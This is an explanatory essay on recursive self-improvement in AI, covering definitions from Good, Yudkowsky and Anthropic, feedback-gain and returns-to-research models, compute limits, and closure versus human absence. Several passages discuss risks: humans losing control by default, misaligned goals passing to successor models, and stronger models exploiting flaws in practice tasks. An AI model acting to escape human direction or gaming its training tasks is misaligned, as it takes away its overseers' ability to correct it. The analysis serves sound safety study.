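# Where recursive self-improvement ends and ordinary AI-assisted progress begins

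## What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps produce a better AI system, which then helps produce an even better one. The idea goes back to the 1960s, and for decades it was speculation about the far future. It is now a practical matter for the companies that build large language models, because their staff use those models to write code, run experiments and test the next models. People disagree about whether this already counts as recursive self-improvement or is the latest case of people using tools to make better tools.

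AI companies also disagree about what the term means. In *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, published in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026, Huamani and Ortutay of the Associated Press reported that some leading companies apply it to any feedback from AI on the improvement of models, while others reserve it for AI that works toward that goal fully autonomously. Depending on the definition, a laboratory began recursive self-improvement years ago or has yet to begin. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, made statements that fit both definitions in March 2026. He said that "every successive model is built by the one before it", but also that the process was not yet fully automated and that he expected it to be by the end of 2027 at the latest.

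The word "recursive" comes from mathematics and programming, where a recursive function takes its own output as its next input. Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, explained it in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* with the example of ancestry, in which one asks who someone's parents are, then who those people's parents are, and so on. In the AI case, one asks a system to create a better system, then asks the new system to do the same. Zittrain pointed out the difficulty that something has to determine what "better" means. If each new system may also revise that standard, the systems could be quite unlike the original after a few generations.

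### How a new model is made

Much of the argument is about which parts of the work AI does. A laboratory that builds a large language model goes through roughly six steps.

1. Ideas. Researchers decide what to change: the design of the network, the training method, the mix of data. They usually try a change on small models first.
2. Code. Engineers write the programs that carry out the change, and the infrastructure that runs them on thousands of chips at once.
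3. Data. The laboratory gathers and filters text, and builds practice tasks on which a model can learn by trial and error.
4. Training run. The chips adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it predicts text better. A further round of training follows on the practice tasks. Where a program can check the answers automatically, as in mathematics and coding, training makes the patterns that led to correct answers more likely.
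5. Evaluation. The laboratory tests the new model's abilities and its safety.
6. Decision to continue. Someone judges the results, releases the model or holds it back, and settles what to try next and how much computing power to give it.

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides this work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next). Favaro and Clark report that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now writes most of the company's code and can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. They still see large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue. So of the steps listed above, AI has moved furthest into writing code and running small experiments, while people still do most of the first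 and last steps.

None of the six steps involves a system inspecting its own thinking and rewriting it. An automatic rule, rather than the engineers or the model, sets the individual weights during training, and what most of them do is unknown. The oldest account of recursive self-improvement would fit this process fairly well, but the best-known account would not.

### A machine that designs machines

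*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) charts the terms that writers have coined for such processes since 1965. Most never spread beyond the publication that introduced them. "Intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement" are among the few that did, though later writers often used them with different meanings.

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

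An ultraintelligent machine would, by definition, be better than people at designing machines. An intelligence explosion doesn't follow from the definition, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Good passes over that possibility when he writes "unquestionably." His starting point is also demanding, since no laboratory in 2026 claims to have a system that outdoes everyone at everything.

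In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) wrote that "Later machines will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines". He pictured the loop as one machine designing another, which matters for the later dispute. He also thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that his theory, adapted from a speculative theory of the brain, would only partly explain its behaviour.

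### A mind that rewrites itself

In late 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave "recursive self-improvement" a narrower meaning during an exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson. He defined it as "an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms", that is, the procedures by which it thinks. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

To explain why this would be new, he sorted the causes of any solved problem into levels. The lowest, which he called the object level, is the concrete problem, such as building a bridge. The next levels up are knowledge, methods for finding knowledge (such as science), and the thinking algorithms of the mind that does the work. The top level, which he called metacognitive, is whatever built that mind, which is natural selection for humans and programmers for an AI.

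Suppose someone asks a sophisticated AI for a chess program. Writing the program does not change the AI. But if someone asks for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and the AI happens to use the old algorithm for its own memory, it can install the new one in itself. It has then changed the system that solves problems by solving an ordinary problem. In Yudkowsky's terms, the object level and the metacognitive level have become the same.

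He compared the difference to spending the interest on a bond versus reinvesting it. He argued that a system that feeds its improvements back into itself should either stall quickly or grow explosively, because steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. His definition therefore describes the structure of the process, and the speed of the process is a separate prediction. Later users of the phrase often conflate the two.

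Even then, Yudkowsky was annoyed by loose use of the term. People kept telling him that humanity was already improving itself recursively, since farming fed inventors and inventors improved farming. He answered that this was different from "directly rewriting your own source code in RAM" (a computer's working memory), and that people had to accept the distinction before they could argue about whether the two would behave alike. Human inventors had improved their knowledge and methods, but their brains had stayed roughly the same.

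Hanson replied that one can describe almost any new thing either as unprecedented or as another example of something familiar, and that the question is which description is most useful. In his description, one type of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other, and chains of aid can form a circle. When the circle is short and the aid is strong, a set of tools may improve together very fast. He wrote that such bursts usually end soon, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

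Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose team invented the computer mouse and pioneered hypertext. In the 1960s, Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. As far as Hanson could see, the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. He thought this was because most tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

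This is decent evidence that a feedback loop of improvement is not enough for rapid growth. It is less relevant to Yudkowsky's case, because the inventors' own minds stayed the same. Today's language models fall between the two cases. People use them as tools, as Engelbart's staff used his, but the models also do some of the thinking, and each new version does it better.

### Successors, and looser uses

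In Anthropic's definition, Favaro and Clark use the term for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The improvement is in the next model, as in Good's account, and the system need not change its own code. Good and Yudkowsky both pictured machines doing the design work, but Anthropic's definition makes the absence of people the test.

Taken literally, the sentence also does not require the successor to be any better, or each round to go faster than the last. Clark's fuller statement, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), does specify "more capable successors". Elsewhere, the essay refers to "full" recursive self-improvement and places it in only one of three possible futures. In another, which the essay presents as favoured by the evidence, AI does most of the development while people still set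 the directions and judge the results, and the gains in efficiency compound. So on Anthropic's own terms, progress could speed up round after round without recursive self-improvement taking place, and a reader who takes the term to mean runaway progress will misread the essay here.

Other uses of the term are much broader. A month before the essay appeared, Anthropic reported signs of "AI contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself", and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) said this process is called recursive self-improvement. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) defines RSI on his blog as "when AI systems help train their successors". Where Anthropic's sentence says "fully autonomously", this definition requires only help, so any model that has fixed a bug in a training program would qualify. Some writers switch senses within a single article. Financial Express'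 *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself* first describes a loop that needs no significant human intervention, then says it is already entering practical use, citing models that write code for human engineers.

In the loosest sense of the term, recursive self-improvement is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. He said that experiments in which AI models train and improve other models have also gone on for years, bringing minor improvements without big creative leaps. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball also describes using AI to improve AI as a longstanding practice, which he classifies as "weak recursion."

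Thickstun's observation seems correct, and it makes the loose sense a poor warning sign, because a loop that has run for years without running away is not in itself evidence that a runaway is near. The observation leaves open what happens as AI takes over more of the steps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, argued in the same report that this shift is what matters, because AI works much faster than people and the process speeds up as AI's share grows. He and Thickstun could agree on all the facts about the past and still expect different things in the next few years.

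### Lermen's objection

The AI safety researcher Simon Lermen argues in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that automated AI research differs from the recursive self-improvement Yudkowsky described, and that the difference changes what to expect.

Lermen starts with self-knowledge, which earlier writers assumed a self-improving AI would have in great detail. On the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems (2007), Steve Omohundro described a self-improving system as one with a model of its own program, its programming language, its hardware and the logic by which it reasons. Current language models lack this knowledge of themselves. Lermen gives the example of an AI whose working memory is too small for research. The kind of AI Yudkowsky described would find the fault and edit its memory directly. A current model might discover from tests that it loses track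 of long tasks without being able to identify what to change. Like human researchers, it would have to select data, tune settings, improve the practice tasks and see whether the scores go up.

This may not matter much for speed. When Lermen posted *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* on the online forum LessWrong, a reader replied that AI advances through more computing power, human research and experiments, while attempts to look inside models and modify them directly have achieved little. The reader saw no reason for that to change. The reply is fair about the past. Researchers have improved neural networks enormously without understanding them, so this lack of understanding can't be much of a barrier, though it does make improvements harder to find.

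Lermen's point about the speed of feedback is stronger. A program that edits itself in memory benefits at once. A better training method has its full effect only after someone has trained a new model with it, which for a large model takes weeks or months on a great many chips. Favaro and Clark accept a version of this limit. Even with development fully automated, they expect the supply of computing power and the discovery of better ways to use it to set the pace. Some improvements take effect sooner. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffolding (the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions) in minutes, and the model works better the same day, though its weights haven't changed. The delay therefore depends on whether an improvement requires training a model.

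The remaining difference is in how well a system could preserve its goals. Omohundro (2008) argued that a system able to modify itself would do so very carefully, because a mistake in its description of its own goals would misdirect everything it did afterwards. Lermen thinks that an AI of Yudkowsky's kind would probably understand how its preferences are encoded, and so might be able to preserve them. A model that trains a successor lacks this advantage. Like its human developers, it has to get a new and opaque system to pursue the intended goals, and each generation may drift further from the last. The process might also go wrong if a stronger new model learns to exploit flaws in the practice tasks that a weaker one designed for it. Favaro and Clark similarly worry that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound as models build their successors.

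Another LessWrong post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, draws much the same line between "easy" and "hard" versions, and concludes that an AI which modifies itself runs no danger of misalignment, since it creates no successor. That goes too far. Omohundro's system has to be careful because it could get the edit wrong, and an AI that keeps its goals perfectly would still be misaligned if those goals were bad to begin with.

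Lermen thinks the distinction matters less than his title suggests. He considers a fast takeoff very likely if an AI can rewrite itself with full self-knowledge. He finds the outlook for automated research more complicated, but still expects it to bring rapid progress. In either case, he expects humans to lose control by default. He thinks the distinction affects how fast AI progresses and how well goals are preserved, but hardly changes the outcome.

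Lermen is right about what Yudkowsky meant in 2008, but the idea is older than that. Good's feedback process required only machines that could design better designers, and no program had to rewrite itself. Good even expected neural circuitry that his own theory could only partly explain, so a laboratory whose opaque models designed their successors better than its staff could would closely match his description. On this view, self-rewriting is one way to produce the feedback, probably the fastest, and the main question about a laboratory is how much each new model contributes to making the next.

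### Three proposed conditions

A stricter test than "AI helped" could require compounding, closure, or the absence of humans. Compounding means that each round of improvement makes the next one larger or quicker. Closure means that an improvement makes the improver itself better, no matter who carries out the steps. How strict closure is depends on what counts as the "self", a question Salvaggio raises. The self could be a single running program, a line of models, or a whole company with its staff and machines. The absence of humans means that AI systems carry out and direct every step, from the first idea to the decision to start another round.

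## When the returns to self-improvement compound

Economists and AI researchers have worked out compounding more exactly than the other conditions, and it most affects how fast AI will progress. A speedup from AI isn't enough to show that a laboratory's returns compound, because three different processes would produce one.

Suppose a laboratory's models gain 10 points a year on some test, and the laboratory adopts an AI tool that doubles the pace to 20. If later models are no more useful for research than that tool, the pace stays at 20, and the laboratory has had a one-off speed-up. In a damped loop, better models help build the next ones, but each round adds less help than the one before, so the pace rises for a while and levels off. In a self-sustaining loop, the added help doesn't shrink, and the pace keeps rising even if the laboratory adds no staff or chips.

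### The feedback sum

The feedback gain, written g, is how much further improvement one unit of improvement causes on its next trip round the loop. Say an engineer finds an improvement worth one point. The better model helps the staff find another g points, those help them find g × g points, and so on. The original point ends up yielding 1 + g + g² + g³ + ..., and if g is below 1 this comes to 1/(1−g). (Multiplying the whole sum by g gives the same sum without its first term, so the sum minus g times the sum equals 1.)

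| Feedback gain g | Total from one unit of improvement | Part due to feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 |

With a gain (g) of 0.2, feedback adds a quarter to whatever people achieve. A gain of 0.9 eventually multiplies it by ten, but the first six trips round the loop, which take three years if each takes six months, bring the total only to about half of that. The total also rises steeply as g gets close to 1, from 10 at 0.9 to 20 at 0.95. An error of a few hundredths in measuring g therefore matters far more at 0.9 than at 0.2, where it makes little difference.

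When g is exactly 1, every trip adds another full point. Above 1, each trip adds more than the last. At 1.1, for instance, the gain per trip doubles about every seven trips. In both cases the total grows without limit, so the formula 1/(1−g) no longer applies. Below 1, the outcome depends on how much work people put in, because feedback only multiplies that work. At 1 or above, even a small improvement keeps producing further gains until g falls or something outside the loop stops them, such as a shortage of chips or a decision by the people in charge.

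A damped loop is easy to mistake for a one-off speed-up. If the staff add 10 points each round by their own efforts and g is 0.5, the gains run 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on towards 20. An outsider sees the pace double and then level off, as it also would with a good tool and no feedback. The difference shows up when g changes, because a rise to 0.75 will move the same staff's gains towards 40 points a round.

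### Returns to research

The sum takes g as given and doesn't explain where it comes from. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider an extreme case in which AI does all the research on AI software while the number of chips stays fixed. They use "software" to mean everything except the hardware, including network designs, training methods, data and scaffolding.

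They begin with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers, the two researchers need three months for it. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows despite the growing workforce. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half, the third takes a little over a month, and in theory the researchers get through infinitely many doublings by month eight. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but because the workforce doubles each time, progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before and slows down if it takes more.

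Eth and Davidson express this with the returns to research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. They count greater ability as well as lower cost, so an improvement also counts as one doubling if it raises the AI researchers' output as much as doubling their number would. We can work out how long each doubling takes in three steps.

1. One doubling of efficiency takes 1/r doublings of all the research ever done, which multiplies the cumulative total by 2^(1/r).
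2. Since the total grows by the same factor every time, each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last.
3. The workforce has meanwhile doubled, so the work takes half as long as it otherwise would. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes a month, small differences in r lead to very different futures.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
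|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 1, 2, 4, 8 | about 85 years |
| 1 | equal | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 months |
| 2 | about 0.71 times as long | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 | about 3.3 months |

Even a loop that is slowing down can improve quickly at first. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, Eth and Davidson calculate about a thirtyfold improvement in a little under a year. They consider this roughly comparable to the yearly improvement in 2025, which included gains from more and better chips.

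The formula depends on five assumptions, which fail in different ways.

- AI does all of the research. While people still do part of it, a doubling of software efficiency less than doubles research input. If it raises research input only by a factor of 2^p, with p below 1, then r has to exceed 1/p for progress to accelerate. When p is 0.5, that means an r above 2. (The tasks that AI can't do also set a limit of their own.)
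- Twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. In practice they may duplicate each other's work, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. It makes an explosion slower and a fizzle milder, but leaves the threshold at 1.
- The number of chips stays fixed. Laboratories will probably go on buying chips, which would make progress faster than the formula gives. If they did stop, r itself might fall, because researchers need chips for experiments.
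- The value of r stays the same. It can't do so forever, since at the physical limit of what the chips can do r is 0. The "infinitely many doublings" are therefore an artefact, and what matters in practice is how far software can improve before r drops below 1.
- Improvements take effect at once. A new model needs months of training, so doublings can't keep getting shorter unless training runs do too. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months (the feedback sum again, 2/(1−0.9)). But shorter runs use up some of the gains in efficiency that would otherwise go into better models.

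### How large is r?

Eth and Davidson rely mainly on estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In image recognition, the computing power needed to train a system to a given quality halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch compared this rate with the growth in the number of people publishing in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. A preliminary analysis suggested that r for language models was at least as high as for image recognition.

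They then adjust r by judgement. Better scaffolding and fine-tuning multiply the gains from better training, which might double r. New abilities that the efficiency figures miss might double it again. Their best guess is then 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because all the historical data come from years when computing power grew quickly. In a footnote, they put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming fixed hardware and no human intervention to slow it down.

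The evidence is thin for such an important number. A count of published authors is a crude measure of research effort, and the image recognition figure describes the compute needed to train a system, whereas the argument depends on the compute needed to run one. Eth and Davidson reply that the two have fallen at similar rates. The adjustments to the estimate are also as large as the estimate itself. The final range runs from the first row of the table above to the last, so a thousandfold improvement could take anywhere from 85 years to a little over three months. I think the estimates are a good reason not to be sure that an explosion can't happen, but they aren't evidence that one will.

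### Where the feedback stood in 2026

While Eth and Davidson describe a future laboratory, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model today's in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, with people, AI systems and chips all contributing to research. They ask about "self-sustaining acceleration" rather than use the disputed label. By this they mean that AI is enough to speed up progress without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs.

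Their basic tool is the elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research, and more research produces better algorithms. Multiplying the elasticities along this loop gives its strength. Progress accelerates by itself if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- the return to research, which is the same idea as r;
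- the rise in research effort when models become more capable;
- the rise in capability when algorithms become more efficient.

If AI did all the research and effort rose in step with software efficiency, the last two numbers would multiply to 1, and the condition would be the same as Eth and Davidson's. In general, the product of all three corresponds to g in the feedback sum. When the product is below 1, progress continues, but its growth rate falls if staff and chips stay fixed. A laboratory that keeps adding both can sustain a steady growth rate.

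In a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Each doubling of training compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 points. Progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if each additional point raised research productivity by about 15%.

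The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold rise in research productivity over the same 16 points. Multiplying the three numbers gives a g of a little under 0.6, so each unit of improvement would eventually yield a little over two.

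Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from self-reports, and faster engineers don't speed up research by the same factor, since research also needs computing power. The figure is also distinct from the measured pace of Anthropic's models. If the true rise was twofold, g is less than 0.3.

Other doubts point in the opposite direction. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the effect of each extra point to be rising, so the latest points may be worth more. The result also depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. One of the estimates they list, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, is tenfold a year for the whole development process instead of threefold for the first stage of training. With his figure and the same fourfold uplift, the product is about 1.2, above the threshold. With a twofold uplift, it is about 0.6, below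 the threshold. Research inputs, however, may be growing faster than threefold, which would lower the product. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The finding that feedback is too weak to sustain itself is the most likely reading of poor data, and one better measurement could change it. In a note on the website of METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two researchers who co-wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

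### Delays and a hardening frontier

A laboratory with a g above 1 might still take years to show it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds a model around this problem. It has four main quantities:

- gain, the amount by which a more capable AI could raise research productivity if nothing got in the way;
- closure, the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and release and reaches the next system;
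- frontier hardness, the rate at which further progress gets more difficult as capability rises;
- delay, the time before an improvement comes back as better research.

Burtsev's recursive reproduction number is gain times closure, divided by hardness. It corresponds to g in the feedback sum, and its threshold is again 1. Suppose that one more unit of capability could raise research productivity by 6%, that half of this increase is realized, and that the same unit makes further progress 4% harder. The number is then 3/4, which is below the threshold, so the loop is damped.

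In this model, more money, researchers or chips speed up progress without changing the number, because they help people find improvements faster but also use up the easy ones faster. The speed of progress therefore doesn't prove whether there is a self-sustaining loop. Added resources can make progress rapid without one, and a loop that has only just crossed the threshold looks like ordinary acceleration at first.

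Delay doesn't affect whether the loop crosses the threshold, but it limits the speed afterwards. However many chips a laboratory has, an extra improvement can't multiply by more than the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, it can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. To go faster, a laboratory would have to shorten the cycle or raise the reproduction number.

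The period above the threshold can also end. As a line of research nears its limits, further improvements become harder to find until the added difficulty outweighs the gain from each one, and successive improvements get smaller again. A new architecture or training method could then make further gains possible and start another such period.

Burtsev ran the model with different strengths of feedback, setting the baseline so that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives in 24 years and superintelligence in 96. Weak feedback that never crossed the threshold shortened these times to about 21 and 74 years. Somewhat stronger feedback, which crossed the threshold briefly and fell back well before AGI, shortened them to about 13 and 25 years. With the strongest feedback, both arrived within five years, less than six months apart. Nobody has measured gain, closure or hardness separately, and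 Burtsev chose the values to show different kinds of behaviour, so these results are not forecasts. They show that a damped loop can bring a distant milestone forward by decades, because its contributions add up over the whole period.

### Scarce computing power

The main objection to a software explosion is that researchers need chips as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand and the number of chips stayed the same, most of the new researchers would have no chips for their experiments.

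Eth and Davidson have several replies. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Small experiments can often predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI showed when it forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers with time to spare could also design experiments better, catch bugs before a run starts and stop failing runs early. And work on prompting or scaffolding needs relatively little computing power.

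The first reply works only if useful experiments stay the same size. Eth and Davidson concede that once the best models are much larger, researchers may learn little from tests on small, old ones, in which case the experiments would have to grow with the models.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily a laboratory can replace research compute with more thinking, whether by people or AI. If it can do so easily, adding many AI researchers makes up for a shortage of chips. Otherwise, the shortage limits how fast research proceeds. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

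A second version of the objection is that some algorithmic improvements may help only with more computing power, so a laboratory with fixed chips could accumulate better algorithms that it can't use. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models (about 2.5-fold a year) than for small ones (about 1.5-fold). But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they kept getting more chips and had little reason to look for alternatives. If chips became scarce, they would look for other methods, but it's hard to know what they would find.

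The number of chips need not stay fixed. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, which lead to better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in a fuller version of their model, where it can help progress cross the threshold. It is slower than the software loop because it requires building factories, power supply and data centres. Political opposition can also interrupt it. In the first three months of 2026, local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

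### Harder ideas

Another common objection is that ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. This is strong evidence that a fixed number of researchers would slow down, but weaker evidence about automated research, where the workforce grows with each improvement. The parameter r compares that growth with the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Software progress could keep slowing under a fixed workforce and still keep accelerating under one that grows as the software improves.

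A better form of the objection is that AI may exhaust the kinds of improvement it is good at. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If it cuts the computing power that process needs by a factor of a hundred, training still needs just over half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which the loop may sustain itself for a time and then stall on the part that AI hasn't improved. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that uses chips at 50% efficiency, for example, can become at most twice as efficient.

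They also distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI might become extremely good at tasks with quick, automatic checks, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at messier work. A real acceleration inside the laboratories might then not show up in the economy, and people who saw it could overestimate what was about to change elsewhere. Narrow abilities may still lead to broader ones, for instance if AI researchers discover a way for models to learn from far less data.

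Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argued in July 2026 that the loop is real and important but probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. He thinks coding may not be the bottleneck in AI research. Researchers also have to choose the right experiments, notice the important conceptual problems and invent new architectures, and he saw no sign that AI systems could do these things. Even if they learned to, he thinks progress might level off because of rising complexity or fundamental limits.

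His claim about current abilities is the part most likely to become outdated. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Favaro and Clark in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Making a single decision is a much smaller task than designing a new architecture, but the trend would weaken his argument if it continued. His second point, that full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration, holds in all of the models above.

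Ord still considers an explosion credible, but he thinks even a temporary acceleration would be dangerous. AI could speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety. A misaligned model could pass its goals on to its successors. If five years of progress happened in one, there could be no smaller accidents along the way for governments and companies to learn from. The first company to accelerate could turn a lead of one year into a lead of many. The danger of inherited goals exists at any value of g, as long as AI does enough of the work. The other three dangers depend on how much progress speeds up, and even a damped loop with a g of 0.8 would make progress five times as fast as it would be with people's efforts alone.

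### A threshold on a sliding scale

Compounding is a matter of degree. Any laboratory whose models help to build better models has a g above zero, so "AI is improving AI" is true whether g is 0.05 or 0.95. But the feedback accounts for very little of the progress at 0.05 and nearly all of it at 0.95.

There is also a threshold at which the expected future changes in kind. Someone who wants the label "recursive self-improvement" to mark a real boundary could reasonably put it there, but the threshold would make a poor warning sign. Estimates near it are too rough to show which side a laboratory is on, and a laboratory can cross it in either direction. Several years just below the threshold, at 0.9, could also change far more than a few months just above it, at 1.1.

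Whether returns compound also depends on whether one measures a single laboratory or several together. In Burtsev's model, laboratories can learn from each other's papers, tools and former employees. If each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.6 of a unit at home and 0.5 at the other, each laboratory's loop is damped on its own, but together they have a g of 1.1.

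## Closing the loop and removing the humans

A laboratory's feedback gain can be high or low whether people or AI systems do the work. But "closing the loop" can mean either closure (improvements come back to make the improver better) or autonomy (AI systems carry out and direct the steps without people). TechCrunch's *RSI is the new AGI*, from May 2026, combines both meanings. It describes the process as becoming a closed loop once AI systems can manage the upgrade cycle better than people, with humans "no longer necessary or even helpful".

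Autonomy can also be high when closure is low. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who now works at Anthropic, has a project called Auto-Research in which AI agents experiment with training a small language model, about the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The agents change the training code, measure the result, keep the change if the score improves, and try again, with little need for a person. But the small model does none of the research, so improving it does not improve the agents. If Karpathy used the same method on the model that runs the agents, closure would rise with no change in autonomy.

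Anthropic is close to the reverse case. Claude writes most of the code for its own successors, so a better Claude helps to build the next one, but people still direct the work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. His post appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

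| | People direct the work | AI systems work without people |
|---|---|---|
| High closure | Anthropic in 2026, where staff use each new Claude to build the next one | A fully automatic laboratory whose research improves its own AI researchers (nobody has built one) |
| Low closure | An insurance company whose programmers use Claude to write billing software | Auto-Research, where agents improve a small model that does no research |

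The cells are approximate, because nobody has measured Anthropic's closure and the insurance company's isn't quite zero, since its fees help Anthropic buy chips. The startup Recursive Superintelligence is aiming for the empty cell. Its founder, Richard Socher, told TechCrunch that he wants to automate the entire process of generating, carrying out and validating research ideas. Even that would not guarantee closure, because the ideas would also have to improve the system that generates them.

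### When "closure" means human absence

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), the largest survey of the field, uses the word "closure" for what is really a measure of autonomy. It sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, first by what the system in each paper improves.

| What the system improves | Papers |
|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use, including its answers, memory and scaffolding | 393 |
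| Its weights, in a training phase | 340 |
| The evaluator that decides what counts as better | 318 |
| The research process itself | 139 |
| None of these (papers on theory, limits and safety) | 60 |

Chen and colleagues then grade "loop closure" by who validates the improvement. At the lowest grade, human-in-the-loop, a person reviews each change, as with coding assistants. At the middle grade, human-on-the-loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite selects the improvements, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. At the top grade, the closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. They place nearly all the papers at the middle grade and found few closed loops of any kind, with the fewest in automated research.

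This scale can rank a process low on closure even when nearly all its improvements return to the improver. Suppose engineers check every line that Claude writes for the next Claude, and the approved code makes the next Claude a better engineer. The work gets the lowest grade because people review it. A model that criticises and rewrites its own essay three times without human review gets the top grade, although it is no better at writing the next essay. Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues separate such cases by how long an improvement lasts. Revised answers vanish when the task ends, some changes to the weights last for a session, and changes to scaffolding can accumulate indefinitely. This ordering is closer to measuring whether improvements return to the improver.

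Chen and colleagues also describe how researchers got better results by making systems less autonomous. Early systems often had a model criticise its own reasoning without outside help. The model mostly couldn't correct its mistakes, and sometimes made its answers worse. Newer systems usually check answers by running code, looking up documents or using a logic solver. Chen and colleagues call this "a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability". The benefit came from having a check outside the model, which doesn't have to involve a person. Whether someone also audits the results is a separate matter.

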